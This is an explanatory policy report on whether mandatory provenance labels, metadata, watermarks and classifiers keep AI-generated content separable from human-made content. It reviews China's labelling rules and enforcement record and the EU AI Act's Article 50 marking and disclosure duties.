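# Do mandatory labels keep AI-generated content separable from human-made content?

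## What provenance labels are and what they must achieve

A provenance label is any visible or hidden sign that indicates how a piece of content was made or who made it. Examples include a caption reading "AI-generated" under a video, a line of data inside an image file, and a faint pattern in the pixels that only software can find. Such labels are older than generative AI, since photographs have long carried caption and credit fields. More recently, China, the European Union, California and South Korea have passed laws requiring companies to mark what their AI systems produce.

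Mandatory labeling laws assume that if synthetic content is marked from the start, people and machines can later tell it apart from human-made content. Separability is how well they can do this, measured by two error rates. The miss rate is the share of synthetic items treated as human-made, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-made items treated as synthetic.

### Four ways to tell synthetic content apart

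A **visible label** is a notice, icon, logo or spoken cue that a person can perceive. The provider (the company that supplies the AI system) can stamp it on the output, the person who posts the content can add it, or a platform (a service that distributes what others upload, such as a social network) can show it beside the post. Anyone can read it without a tool, but almost anyone can also crop it out or paste it onto something else, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft study of marking methods. Providers don't always require it. Google now lets users remove the visible label from its AI content while a hidden mark stays, as Bonk reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (2026). OpenAI tells users of its image tools to ask for a visible label in the prompt if they want one.

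**Embedded metadata** is machine-readable information about the content's origin, stored in the same file. The older kind is unsigned. Google and Meta read one unsigned set of fields, called IPTC after the press body that maintains it, to label AI images (Rijo 2026, *Explaining IPTC metadata*). Anyone with an editing program can rewrite those fields.

Content Credentials are signed labels that follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The tool that makes or edits a file writes a manifest, which is a list of statements about where the file came from, what happened to it and whether AI was used. The tool adds a hash, a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does, and signs the manifest with a private key. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and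 checks the signature against a list of trusted signers.

A forger therefore cannot alter the record unnoticed, but anyone can delete it. A valid signature shows who vouched for the statements and that nothing has changed since. The C2PA says explicitly that it does not judge whether the statements are true. Use of the standard is optional, and the coalition begins with "Maybe" when it answers whether people should distrust media without credentials.

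Ordinary handling can remove this metadata. OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots as ways this can happen. A screenshot, for example, creates a new file from the pixels on the screen and doesn't copy the original file's metadata.

A **watermark** here means an imperceptible signal in the content itself (in text, in the choice of words) that a matching detector can find. The provider adds it during generation or just afterwards. An image watermark can survive a screenshot because it is in the pixels. A watermark holds far less information than a manifest, and some outputs are too short to contain one. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a single vowel, which has only five possible answers.

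Only someone with the detector can read a watermark, but providers have reason to be careful about who can use it, because an attacker who can query it freely can learn from the results how to remove or forge the mark. Watermarks are still becoming more common. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies, Google, Meta and Amazon, that had deployed imperceptible watermarks. OpenAI's images now carry SynthID, Google's watermark, alongside Content Credentials, and Apple has added an invisible watermark for pictures that its phones generate or edit with AI, according to Ubergizmo's *Your iPhone Photos Get Invisible AI Watermarks; How To Check* (2026).

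How well a watermark survives depends heavily on what happens to the file. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Chinese company Tencent, reports results for nine image watermarks on the same test, with detectors tuned to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The strongest, VINE-R, was still detectable in 99.8% of images after an AI model regenerated them, but in only 36.3% after a model turned them into video. TrustMark was detectable in only 21.7% of images after regeneration.

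A **classifier** guesses from the content alone whether AI made it. It needs no mark, so there is nothing to strip, and it is the only one of these methods that can be used on content whose maker refused to cooperate. Its weakness is that it learns the traces of particular generators and kinds of file. Young and colleagues put the accuracy of Microsoft's own detectors at roughly 95% for known generators when nobody is trying to fool the detectors, and cite research that found the precision of off-the-shelf image detectors below 70% on hard test sets. In the comparisons that Jia and colleagues collected, one detector's accuracy fell from 98.2% on one set of images to 76.7% on another. When images had been recaptured, for example by photographing a screen, several established methods caught between 0.1% and 46.3% of the fakes.

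### One image from generator to web crawl

When someone asks a chatbot for a picture of a flooded street, the first step in labeling it depends on the provider, whose servers can write Content Credentials into the file and a watermark into the pixels. If the picture comes instead from an open model on a home computer, it may be created without either mark, and later steps will then have no mark to restore.

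The user then downloads the picture. Saving the original file can keep both the credentials and the watermark. Taking a screenshot or converting the file drops the credentials but usually leaves the watermark. If the user crops the picture in an app that does not support the standard, the old manifest may stay attached, but its hash no longer matches the picture, so the check fails.

When a picture is uploaded, the platform may compress it to save space, and its software may discard the manifest in the process. A platform that wants to keep the information can read the credentials first and then show a visible label or pass the manifest on. It may also be able to recover a lost manifest if the provider has stored a copy in an online database. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes how the watermark can serve as a pointer to that copy. A fingerprint,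 which is a short code computed from the picture and matched against a registry, can do the same. Both methods require someone to maintain the database and the platform to check it.

Next, a second user reposts the picture on another site. The first platform's visible label was part of its page, not the image, so the repost lacks it. Only the watermark is left, and the image has by now been compressed two or three times and perhaps cropped. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested openly available methods on altered copies of images and found that watermarks and fingerprints together still identified 69% of them.

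Finally, a crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk, copies the picture into a dataset for training AI models. Jia and colleagues observe that collection at this scale often removes the record of where material came from. If the dataset's builder resizes every image to a standard size, any surviving credentials break. The watermark may still be in the pixels, but it helps only if the builder checks for it, which requires a separate detector for each watermarking scheme in use. OpenAI's public checking tool, for instance, finds only signals from OpenAI's own products.

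### How the losses multiply

The picture's journey has three places where marks drop out, and each has a rate. Coverage is the share of synthetic content that is marked when it is made. Survival is the share of those marks still readable after editing, uploading, downloading and reposting. Jia and colleagues define much the same quantity as a probability: take the changes a file is likely to undergo on its actual route, and ask how often the signal is still recoverable afterwards. Laboratory tests with a fixed list of distortions measure something narrower. Recognition is the share of surviving marks that someone checks and recognises. The share of synthetic content that a sorter correctly recognises, R, is the product:

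R = coverage × survival × recognition

If the sorter treats everything else as human-made, the miss rate is 1 − R. What matters to anyone using the supposedly clean pile is how much synthetic content remains in it. Let s be the synthetic share of all content, and assume for the moment that there are no false positives. Then

synthetic share of the unlabelled pool = s(1 − R) / [s(1 − R) + 1 − s]

The top of the fraction is the synthetic content that slipped through, and the bottom adds all the human-made content to it.

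As a hypothetical example, suppose 35% of content is synthetic, with coverage of 80%, survival of 60% and recognition of 80%. Multiplying the last three figures gives R = 38%, and the "clean" pool is still about 25% synthetic. The table keeps s at 35% and varies the rest.

| Coverage | Survival | Recognition | R | Synthetic share of the unlabelled pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 38% | 25% |
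| 100% | 60% | 80% | 48% | 22% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 64% | 16% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% | 7% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 1.6% |

R cannot exceed the smallest of the three factors. If a law achieved perfect compliance among providers and changed nothing else, the synthetic share of the pool would fall from 25% to 22%. Reducing that share below 5% requires a rate of about 97% at every stage.

False positives cause human-made items to be treated as synthetic. In a billion items with the same 35% synthetic share, 650 million are human-made, and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 6.5 million of them. About 95% of the flagged items would still be synthetic, because there is so much synthetic content to find. That share falls when synthetic items are rare. Jia and colleagues work through a case in which 1% of items are synthetic and a detector catches 90% of them with a 1% false-positive rate.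 Only about 48% of the items it flags are synthetic. In a billion items, that is 9 million correct flags and 9.9 million false ones.

Watermark detectors can make such errors too, though classifiers are the more obvious source. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the built-in detector of every TrustMark version they tried reported a watermark in 5.9 to 15.3% of images that had none. The sample was only 85 images, but even at the lower rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 38 million of 650 million human-made items.

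Their remedy is to test for a particular message instead of any valid one. The verifier counts how many decoded bits match the expected message and sets the threshold so that random bits would reach it at most once in a million tries. This works only if the verifier has the expected message and the mark is long enough. A 16-bit mark is too short, since random bits match all 16 about once in 65,000 tries.

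### Two purposes, two standards

Labels have two main purposes, and how much sorting error is tolerable depends on the purpose. The first is to keep AI-generated material out of the web data used to train AI models, because models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare patterns and quality, an effect known as model collapse. The second is to tell the public whether the content they see is AI-generated.

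The operator of a training filter cares about the synthetic share of the whole pool and can discard anything doubtful, since discarding a photograph harms nobody and there are plenty more. The operator can therefore use crude tools. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a classifier is run on the unlabelled pool from the example above, catches 70% of the synthetic items that the marks missed and wrongly rejects 10% of the human-made ones. The synthetic share falls from 25% to about 10%, but the filter discards 65 million human-made items in every billion. A developer might accept that, provided the losses do not fall mainly on one kind of author or subject. A platform that publicly labelled 65 million genuine items as AI-generated would be in serious trouble.

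A viewer needs the right answer about the one item in front of them. In the same example, learning that an item has no label only lowers the chance that it is synthetic from 35% to 25%. The drop is probably even smaller for the items that matter most. Someone who makes a fake flood picture to deceive people will strip the marks or pick a tool that never adds them, so R for deceptive content is likely to be well below the average. Jia and colleagues insist on separating ordinary processing from attacks by someone who chooses a method after studying the verifier, because a single robustness figure that mixes the two doesn't accurately describe either.

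False alarms are also more dangerous here because people can cause them deliberately. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI system to make a close copy of a genuine photograph, then runs the copy through a detector, which correctly identifies it as synthetic. The attacker uses that result to dispute the original. The only protection they consider trustworthy is a digital signature on the original file, which means labelling genuine content as well as synthetic content. Some cameras and phones from Nikon, Leica, Canon and Google already support such signatures.

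### Why compare content with goods

Sellers and regulators of physical goods have faced a similar problem for much longer. A shopper cannot see whether cooking oil came from a genetically modified crop, whether minced beef contains horse, whether honey contains syrup, or whether the tin in a phone financed an armed group. These products pass through many hands and across borders before they are sold, and somebody along the way can often make money from a false label. Governments and industries responded with labels and with traceability, meaning records that link a product to its origin through every change of hands. Those systems have been running long enough for outsiders to check the results, which is not yet true of most AI labelling laws.

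The comparison with physical goods may fail because content can be copied for free, so a single unlabelled picture can become a million. Altering content is also free, whereas a trader passing off horse as beef has to buy the horse. An auditor can check whether more certified honey leaves a warehouse than entered it, but can't do the same for files. When the paperwork is in doubt, a laboratory can test some goods directly, while content can only be checked with a classifier. Most of these differences make labelling harder for content than for goods. A scheme that worked for beef might therefore still fail for images, but if a scheme failed even for beef, where cheating takes money and effort, that would be a bad sign for content labels.

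## China's labelling rules and their enforcement

China has required labels on some synthetic media since 2020, and its current rules cover every point at which a picture can lose its marks. Providers must mark what their systems generate, nobody may maliciously remove the marks, and platforms must check for them and tell viewers what they find. On paper, this may be the most comprehensive of the main approaches to provenance, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), the Oxford China Policy Lab's review of nearly ten months of enforcement. This makes China a good place to look for signs that mandatory labels can keep synthetic content separable.

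### From audio and video to everything synthetic

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the first labelling rule in 2019 with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The rule took effect on 1 January 2020 and applied only to online audio and video. Article 11 required a "prominent" label on inauthentic material produced or spread using deep learning or virtual reality, and banned using those technologies for fake news. The rule set no technical standard for prominence.

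Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, extended labelling duties to platforms. Under Article 9, a platform that discovers synthetic information without a prominent label must add one before transmitting the item further.

The deep synthesis provisions of 2022, in force since 10 January 2023, set up the two-layer labelling system that China still uses. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for generating or altering content with AI. The provisions extended the labelling duty to text, images and virtual scenes. Article 16 requires a hidden label on all such content, and Article 17 adds a visible label where the content might confuse or mislead the public. OCPL notes that the rules do not clearly define what counts as confusing.

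In March 2025, four agencies published the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which set out how to apply these principles. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and apply to any text, image, audio, video or virtual scene generated or synthesised using AI. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect the same day and specifies the dimensions of visible labels and how to write hidden labels into different file formats. The Measures implement the deep synthesis provisions, which remain in force alongside the older rules on audio, video and algorithms.

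Article 5 of the Measures requires companies to embed a hidden label in the metadata of AI-generated files, but only encourages watermarks. In an official explanation translated in Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* (2025), the CAC said it would not insist on hidden marks in text or watermarks in multimedia files because they were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. It preferred low-cost methods such as a line of text, a rhythm in the audio or a field in the file's metadata.

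That decision made the rules workable within six months, but it also means that a screenshot does not copy the compulsory hidden label. The standard reserves some metadata fields for information on whether the label is intact and still matches the content, which is roughly what the signature in Content Credentials is for. The CAC described those fields as room for future development.

### Who must do what

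The Measures assign duties to four groups, starting with service providers. Under Article 4, as translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a provider whose output might confuse the public must put a visible label at a suitable place in the text, audio or image, and on the opening screen of a video or around the player. If users can download, copy or export the output, the exported file must also contain the label. The embedded metadata must state that the content is synthetic and include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item.

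Large companies had begun to comply by the time the rules took effect. The chatbot of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, showed an "AI-generated" notice and added a disclaimer to text that users copied from it, according to Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

Before listing an app, an app store must ask whether the app offers generative AI and, if so, check the developer's labelling documents. Huawei has added a dedicated review of AI registration and labelling to its store, according to the CAC's notice on its 2026 campaign, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). These checks can improve labelling coverage, but only among apps that go through a store.

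Platforms have the hardest task because they receive files from many sources. Article 6 requires them to sort uploads by the available evidence of AI generation and to show a notice that reflects how strong that evidence is.

| What the platform finds | Category | What the notice must tell viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata stating that the content is synthetic | Confirmed | The content is AI-generated |
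| No such metadata, but the uploader says it is synthetic | Declared | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

In all three cases the platform must also add its own metadata to the file, including its name or code and, as Inside Privacy (2025) explains, whether the content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI-generated content. This is useful because it gives a file that has lost its original label a new one, which the next platform or a web crawler could read. However, a wrong guess by one platform can also stay in the file when it is shared elsewhere.

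The evidence gets much weaker from the first row to the last. The generator supplies the metadata, but a declaration depends on the uploader's honesty, and a suspicion depends on what a classifier or human reviewer happens to notice. When uploaders mean to deceive, the system can rely only on the suspicions in the third row.

Users must declare synthetic content when they publish it and apply the platform's label. Article 10 also forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or to supply tools for doing so. The Measures contain no schedule of fines, and under Article 13 each agency handles violations under the existing laws it enforces.

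In May 2026 the CAC made the declaration harder to skip for short videos. Platforms must now make users choose one of six tags before publishing a video: fictional or staged content, AI-generated content, marketing, repost, personal opinion, or "no label needed". According to *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (申, 2026), a commentary on a state news site, platforms put the requirement fully into effect on 14 June. The commentary presents it as a move from punishing violations afterwards to blocking them beforehand.

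In 央视新闻's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026), reporters from the state broadcaster tried the upload forms of twelve platforms. Ten forced them to choose a tag, but JD, an online retailer, and Baidu's publishing service Baijiahao let them post with one click. Both companies had been in the pilot that began in March. Even when a tag is required, an uploader can post a synthetic video by choosing "no label needed", a tag that viewers do not see.

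### The lawful route to output without a visible label

Many professional users of AI do not want a visible label on their images, and Article 9 gives them a way to avoid it. A provider may supply content without a visible label if its service agreement states the user's labelling duties and responsibilities, and if it keeps logs, including who received the content, for at least six months. The embedded metadata must stay in the file. According to the CAC's explanation, users must also declare the content and add a visible label before releasing it to the public.

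A file may therefore lawfully leave the provider without a visible label, and it will have one afterwards only if the user or a platform adds it. The logs could help an investigator trace a harmful video to the person who requested it, but viewers and other platforms cannot consult them. A provider may also delete the logs after six months, while the video can circulate for years.

Companies have begun to sell unlabelled output under this exemption. OCPL compared services from ByteDance, the company behind the video app Douyin. Its short-video service, Dramart, directs users to a version without the visible label and explains the legal duties that come with it. Its image and video generator Dreamina, called Jimeng in Chinese, puts visible labels on free users' output and gives paying subscribers files without them. Seedance 2.0, a ByteDance service for customers abroad, omits the label by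 default.

The Measures do not regulate the price of unlabelled output, and OCPL cautions that how much providers earn from it is speculative. But when only the free version labels its output, people have a reason to pay for one that doesn't, and those who pay are more likely to be producing content in volume or for money. If many of them then don't declare that their content is AI-generated, visible labels will be more common on casual output than on professional output.

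Other users remove labels without asking the provider. OCPL found free tools and paid services for this in China. Article 10 prohibits them when the purpose is malicious, and the CAC's campaigns target them, but they still exist.

### Campaigns, penalties and court cases

The CAC enforces its rules largely through campaigns known as Qinglang, or "clear and bright". It picks a set of problems, gives its local offices and the platforms some months to work on them, and then publishes totals. The police run parallel campaigns, mainly against people who spread false information. OCPL found it unclear how the CAC and the police divide the work.

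The best-known total, 960,000 items removed, predates the labelling rules, though it is often cited alongside them. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reported that the CAC announced the figure on 20 June 2025, for a campaign that had started in April. The campaign covered face-swapping and voice-cloning as well as missing labels, so an unknown share of the removals had nothing to do with labelling.

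That campaign also appears to have been unusually concentrated in Shanghai. The city's regulator alone had counted more than 820,000 removed posts by 12 June, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). That is most of the national figure, if both offices counted in the same way. Shanghai's regulator oversees several large platforms, including the lifestyle app Rednote (Xiaohongshu) and the video site Bilibili, which may partly explain the concentration. Still, the concentration suggests that the totals reflect where regulators and platforms were active as much as where the violations were.

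Regulators first enforced the new Measures against apps. In November 2025 they summoned the operators of "a batch of" apps that had not labelled AI content properly, set deadlines for corrections, and removed some apps from stores or shut them down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025).

The clearest count of labelling enforcement dates from February 2026, when the CAC announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called it the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became compulsory. The violations included invented stories and impersonations of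 public figures, so the figures cover more than missing labels.

On 28 April the CAC found that three ByteDance services, the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the Jimeng generator, had not effectively implemented the labelling rules. Reuters reported summonses, correction orders, warnings and penalties for those responsible, but gave no details of the penalties. Jimeng sells clean files to subscribers, but the reports do not indicate that the CAC objected to that. The case shows that labelling coverage can fail even at one of China's biggest AI companies, eight months after the rules took effect.

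Two days later the CAC launched a four-month campaign against AI misuse, from disinformation to what it called "digital swill", as Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported. The first phase explicitly targeted weak labelling, along with unregistered models, poor safety filters and the poisoning of AI training data. By early July regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and counted some 6 million removed items.

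The second phase ran until about the start of September and focused on harmful content. The CAC's notice, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (中国网信网, 2026), listed cases such as fake disaster footage, sexualised images of public figures and disturbing cartoons for children. Most of these would have been illegal or against platform rules even if labelled.

In a separate count for short videos, 新华网's *短视频内容标注不规范 中央网信办从严处置一批账号* (2026) reports that platforms removed 241,000 videos that broke the tagging rules and corrected or added tags 1.275 million times in the two months to 10 July 2026. These figures cover all six tags. The examples listed in *短视频内容标注不规范？* (崔, 2026) are staged dramas, including one with actors posing as a single father who delivers food with a child in tow, and none mentions AI.

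OCPL reports that people upload more than 130 million videos a day across the Chinese internet. For scale, the last column of the table shows how long it takes people to upload as many videos as the number of items that regulators and platforms removed.

| Announced | What the count covers | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Equivalent upload time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2025 | AI misuse, before the Measures took effect | 960,000 | 3,700 | 11 minutes |
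| 12 February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | 543,000 | 13,421 | 6 minutes |
| 6 July 2026 | AI misuse, first phase | 6 million | 26,000 | 66 minutes |
| 10 July 2026 | Short videos that broke any tagging rule | 241,000 | 21,000 | 3 minutes |
| 2 September 2026 | AI misuse, second phase | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 62 minutes |

This comparison is rough, because many removed items were not videos and most uploads are presumably not synthetic. But if only 5% of the uploaded videos were synthetic, that would be 6.5 million a day, and everything removed in both phases of the 2026 campaign would equal less than two days of synthetic uploads.

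OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports a larger figure of more than 98,000 accounts removed. It does not give the period covered, so this figure may overlap with the others.

The police cases concern falsehood more than labelling. In March 2025 a man named Xu got eight days' detention for using an AI app to write a rumour about a celebrity's gambling losses. A year later, police in Gansu and Henan penalised people for AI-made war reports and disaster news, according to OECD's *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated Misinformation Online* (2026). Such penalties may deter people from spreading fakes, but they give no reason to label a harmless synthetic video, and someone who wants to keep training data clean needs that label just as much.

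Courts have played a smaller part so far. In a case made public in May 2026, the operator of a well-known social platform sued two companies whose AI tools mass-produced fake product recommendations. EHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) calls the case the first of its kind in China. The court ruled that the service was unfair competition, ordered the companies to stop it and awarded 100,000 yuan in damages, according to OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026).

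The case concerned short texts, where the labelling system is weakest. A recommendation pasted into an app carries no file metadata, and the CAC chose not to require a hidden mark in the text itself. Taking action against the company that makes the tool may work better than trying to identify each AI-generated post.

An older dispute shows how a visible mark can be lost when an image moves between platforms. In February 2023 a user posted a signed portrait made with the image model Stable Diffusion on Rednote. Four days later another person cropped out the signature and used the picture to illustrate an article on Baijiahao without giving a source. The Beijing Internet Court found that copyright protected the image, as recorded in 北京互联网法院's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025). The mark was an author's signature, not an AI label, but a visible label can be cropped out in the same way.

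### Rednote

Rednote has gone further than the state requires. OCPL reports that from January to April 2026 the platform handled over a million cases of AI-related misconduct, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI software and nearly 150,000 fake posts made with AI. Those accounts number about thirty times as many as regulators penalised nationwide in the first phase of the 2026 campaign, so the official totals can't be a full record of what platforms do.

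OCPL attributes this effort to the company's business. Rednote markets itself as a place where people share real experiences, and automated accounts undermine that. A platform that earns money from traffic alone might keep them. If that is right, how much AI-generated content is separated from human-made content for viewers in China depends a good deal on which app they use, even though the same Measures apply to all apps.

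Most of Rednote's million cases were about who was running an account rather than whether a picture or text had a label. The 150,000 fake posts are more relevant to labelling. Rednote receives more than 9 million posts a day, or over a billion in four months, so the fakes it acted on made up about one post in 7,000, and nobody outside the company knows how many it missed.

### What gets through and what gets wrongly flagged

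Unlabelled AI video was easy to find on Chinese platforms. In February 2026, after the CAC had begun pressing platforms about it, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk saw many such videos on Rednote. OCPL reports that in early June, during the next campaign, there were still many on Rednote and in WeChat's video channels. Labelling was better among micro-dramas, which are very short serials watched on phones. Reporters who browsed some in September for 新浪财经's *记者调查：部分AI微短剧仍未标注AI* (2026) found that most but not all of the AI-made ones had labels.

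None of these checks used a random sample, so they cannot give a miss rate. They also leave out synthetic videos good enough to pass as real, because a person browsing can count only the videos that look synthetic. The checks do show that a missing notice on a Chinese platform does not prove that a person made the content.

Platforms also make the opposite error of labelling human-made work as AI-generated, and creators resent it. OCPL describes complaints from Rednote and Weibo users whose own writing, often modelled on popular templates, was flagged as AI. Digital artists have had their work marked "may contain AI", and some now livestream their drawing to prove that they did it. Livestreaming takes time, and it cannot help artists prove that they made pictures they have already finished.

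Article 10 forbids harming others through improper labelling, but the Measures contain no procedure for contesting a label. A platform that misses synthetic content risks a summons or a penalty from the CAC, while a false flag mostly harms the creator, so cautious platforms will probably flag too much. OCPL points out that this can lead people who fear a false flag to look for ways to avoid detection, which then also help people with something to hide.

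A correct label does not always help either. *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (张, 2026), a Workers' Daily commentary, describes videos about "Xiaohai", an AI-generated poor boy from a single-parent home who sold goods to sympathetic older viewers. The accounts had labelled the videos in small type, as the rules require, yet one viewer took a train to visit him. In 张's view, the label had become something like a permit for fraud. The CAC has since begun a two-month campaign against false personas in short videos, whether or not the videos are labelled.

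### How hard does a platform have to look?

GB 45438-2025 gives precise figures for visible labels but none for detection. OCPL identifies the basic gap in the system as the lack of a binding standard for how much of the synthetic content in circulation a platform must find. The regulator has issued practice guidance on detection, but it is vague and not binding.

The wording of the Measures widens the gap. A platform must check every file for metadata, but it has to label an undeclared file without metadata only if it detects a visible label or other traces of AI. If the rule is read literally, a platform with a poor detector has fewer videos to label than a platform with a good one. The CAC can still summon a company whose efforts it considers inadequate, so platforms have a reason to try, but they can't know in advance what standard they must meet.

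A hypothetical day of uploads shows what such a standard would have to handle. Suppose again that 5% of the 130 million videos are synthetic. Suppose also that half of those arrive with their metadata, that uploaders declare 40% of the rest, and that the platforms' classifiers catch 60% of what then remains but wrongly flag 1% of human-made videos.

| Daily uploads | Videos |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, confirmed by metadata | 3.25 million |
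| Synthetic, declared by the uploader | 1.3 million |
| Synthetic, correctly flagged as suspected | 1.17 million |
| Synthetic, missed | 0.78 million |
| Human-made, wrongly flagged as suspected | 1.24 million |

The platforms would recognise 88% of synthetic videos, a good result by the standards of the previous section. They would still miss 780,000 every day, enough for any researcher with a phone to find dozens. Slightly more than half of the "suspected" notices would be on human-made videos. The complaints that Chinese platforms miss obvious fakes and accuse honest creators could therefore both be true whether the system works fairly well or catches a third of synthetic videos.

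The Cyberspace Administration of China's totals count what platforms and regulators removed. A rising total can mean more violations, more enforcement effort or a broader definition of the offence. Telling these apart would require a compliance rate, which the agency has not published. The totals also omit the number of synthetic uploads, the share with intact metadata and the number of false flags.

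### Failure or deterrence

Judged by the text of the law, the system is failing. Article 10 makes no exception for small accounts or harmless clips, so every undeclared synthetic video that ChinaTalk and OCPL came across was a violation by the person who posted it. The hidden label was supposed to help platforms catch such cases, but evidently it often does not reach the platform or the platform does not act on it. Three services from one of the country's largest AI companies were out of compliance eight months after the deadline. Sellers offer label removal despite an explicit ban. After a year of campaigns, unlabelled AI video is still easy to find.

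OCPL interprets the same record differently. In its view, Chinese regulators do not expect full compliance and mainly watch whether violations stay within acceptable limits. When AI-made rumours or scams become too conspicuous, regulators launch a campaign and punish some accounts and companies as a warning to others. Between campaigns, they may tolerate a fair amount of evasion. Their aim is to keep disinformation low enough to preserve public trust, and they can adjust periodic pressure more easily than a fixed technical standard.

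The CAC issues warnings and correction orders to large companies and reserves account closures for more blatant deceivers. Its published cases overwhelmingly involve fraud, impersonation and panic, and rarely harmless unlabelled content such as a landscape. Platforms also seem to comply under pressure, at least where compliance is easy to check. Ten of the twelve platforms had the compulsory tags in place within about a month of the May order.

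Almost any outcome fits the deterrence reading, which is its weakness. No Chinese regulator has stated what range is tolerable, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system is within it. No measurement from before September 2025 exists for comparison, and the totals would look much the same whether a campaign deterred people from posting unlabelled content or merely removed their posts.

OCPL's account is still the more plausible description of what the regulators are trying to do. But a level of unlabelled content that is tolerable for public order may be too high for sorting AI-generated content from human-made content. A regulator can tolerate millions of harmless unlabelled videos, but sorting depends on the share of synthetic videos that end up with a notice. The CAC could estimate that share by uploading marked and unmarked test files to each platform and counting how many get a notice,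 much as the state broadcaster's reporters tested the upload forms.

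## The European and Californian duty to mark AI output

While China's rules make platforms look for synthetic content, the European Union and California put the main duty on the companies whose systems generate it, which must mark their output. Both laws began to apply on 2 August 2026 and require these companies to give the public a way to check for the marks, which also lets outsiders test how well the marks work.

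### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the duty to mark AI output between providers and deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation, such as a newspaper or an advertising agency, that uses an AI system under its own authority.

Under Article 50(2), providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as AI-generated or altered. A hidden mark that only the company can read is not enough, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, issued on 20 July 2026. The duty applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

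Article 50(2) exempts AI from the marking duty when it helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in, and it also exempts some uses by law enforcement. The Commission's examples of exempt work include correcting grammar, translating a text and colouring a black-and-white photograph. Summaries, face swaps and edits that change a picture's meaning by removing a person need a mark. The guidelines also exclude source code and very short outputs, such as single words, from the duty.

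These exclusions make sense in a law against deception, since few people are deceived by unmarked code. But developers train language models on both code and translated text, and the European marks will not help them find the synthetic part of either.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes with a label that people can see or hear without a tool, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check does not count as a review, but an editor who checks the facts of an AI-drafted article can publish it without a visible label.

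The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented flood is a deepfake, while a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. Deployers must also consider whether the audience is likely to include children, the elderly or others who are easier to mislead.

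The labelling duty also depends on context. An advertisement can show a real car against an AI-generated background without a label, as long as it doesn't mislead people about the car. An AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deepfake. Films, satire and other evidently creative works still need a disclosure, but one that doesn't spoil the work.

Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, argues that such thresholds are a central difficulty of labelling, because beauty filters, AI captions and extended backgrounds don't fit neatly into real or fake. The paper discusses a March draft. The July guidelines use examples to settle some of these cases but leave many for the deployer to assess case by case, and the deployer may have a commercial reason to avoid a label.

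### The exemption for private people

Article 2(10) exempts people from the deployer's duties when they use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission says the exemption covers people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. But anyone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional.

In the earlier example of the fake picture of a flooded street, the provider of the image generator must mark the file. A news site that makes the picture with the generator must label it visibly, and so must an influencer who makes a living from such posts. A private person who posts it to frighten the neighbours has no labelling duty under the AI Act, although other laws may apply. In China, that person would have to declare that the picture is synthetic.

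Hosting other people's content does not make a platform a deployer under the AI Act. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people see them, but the Act does not require it. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on platforms, has its own rules on deceptive media.

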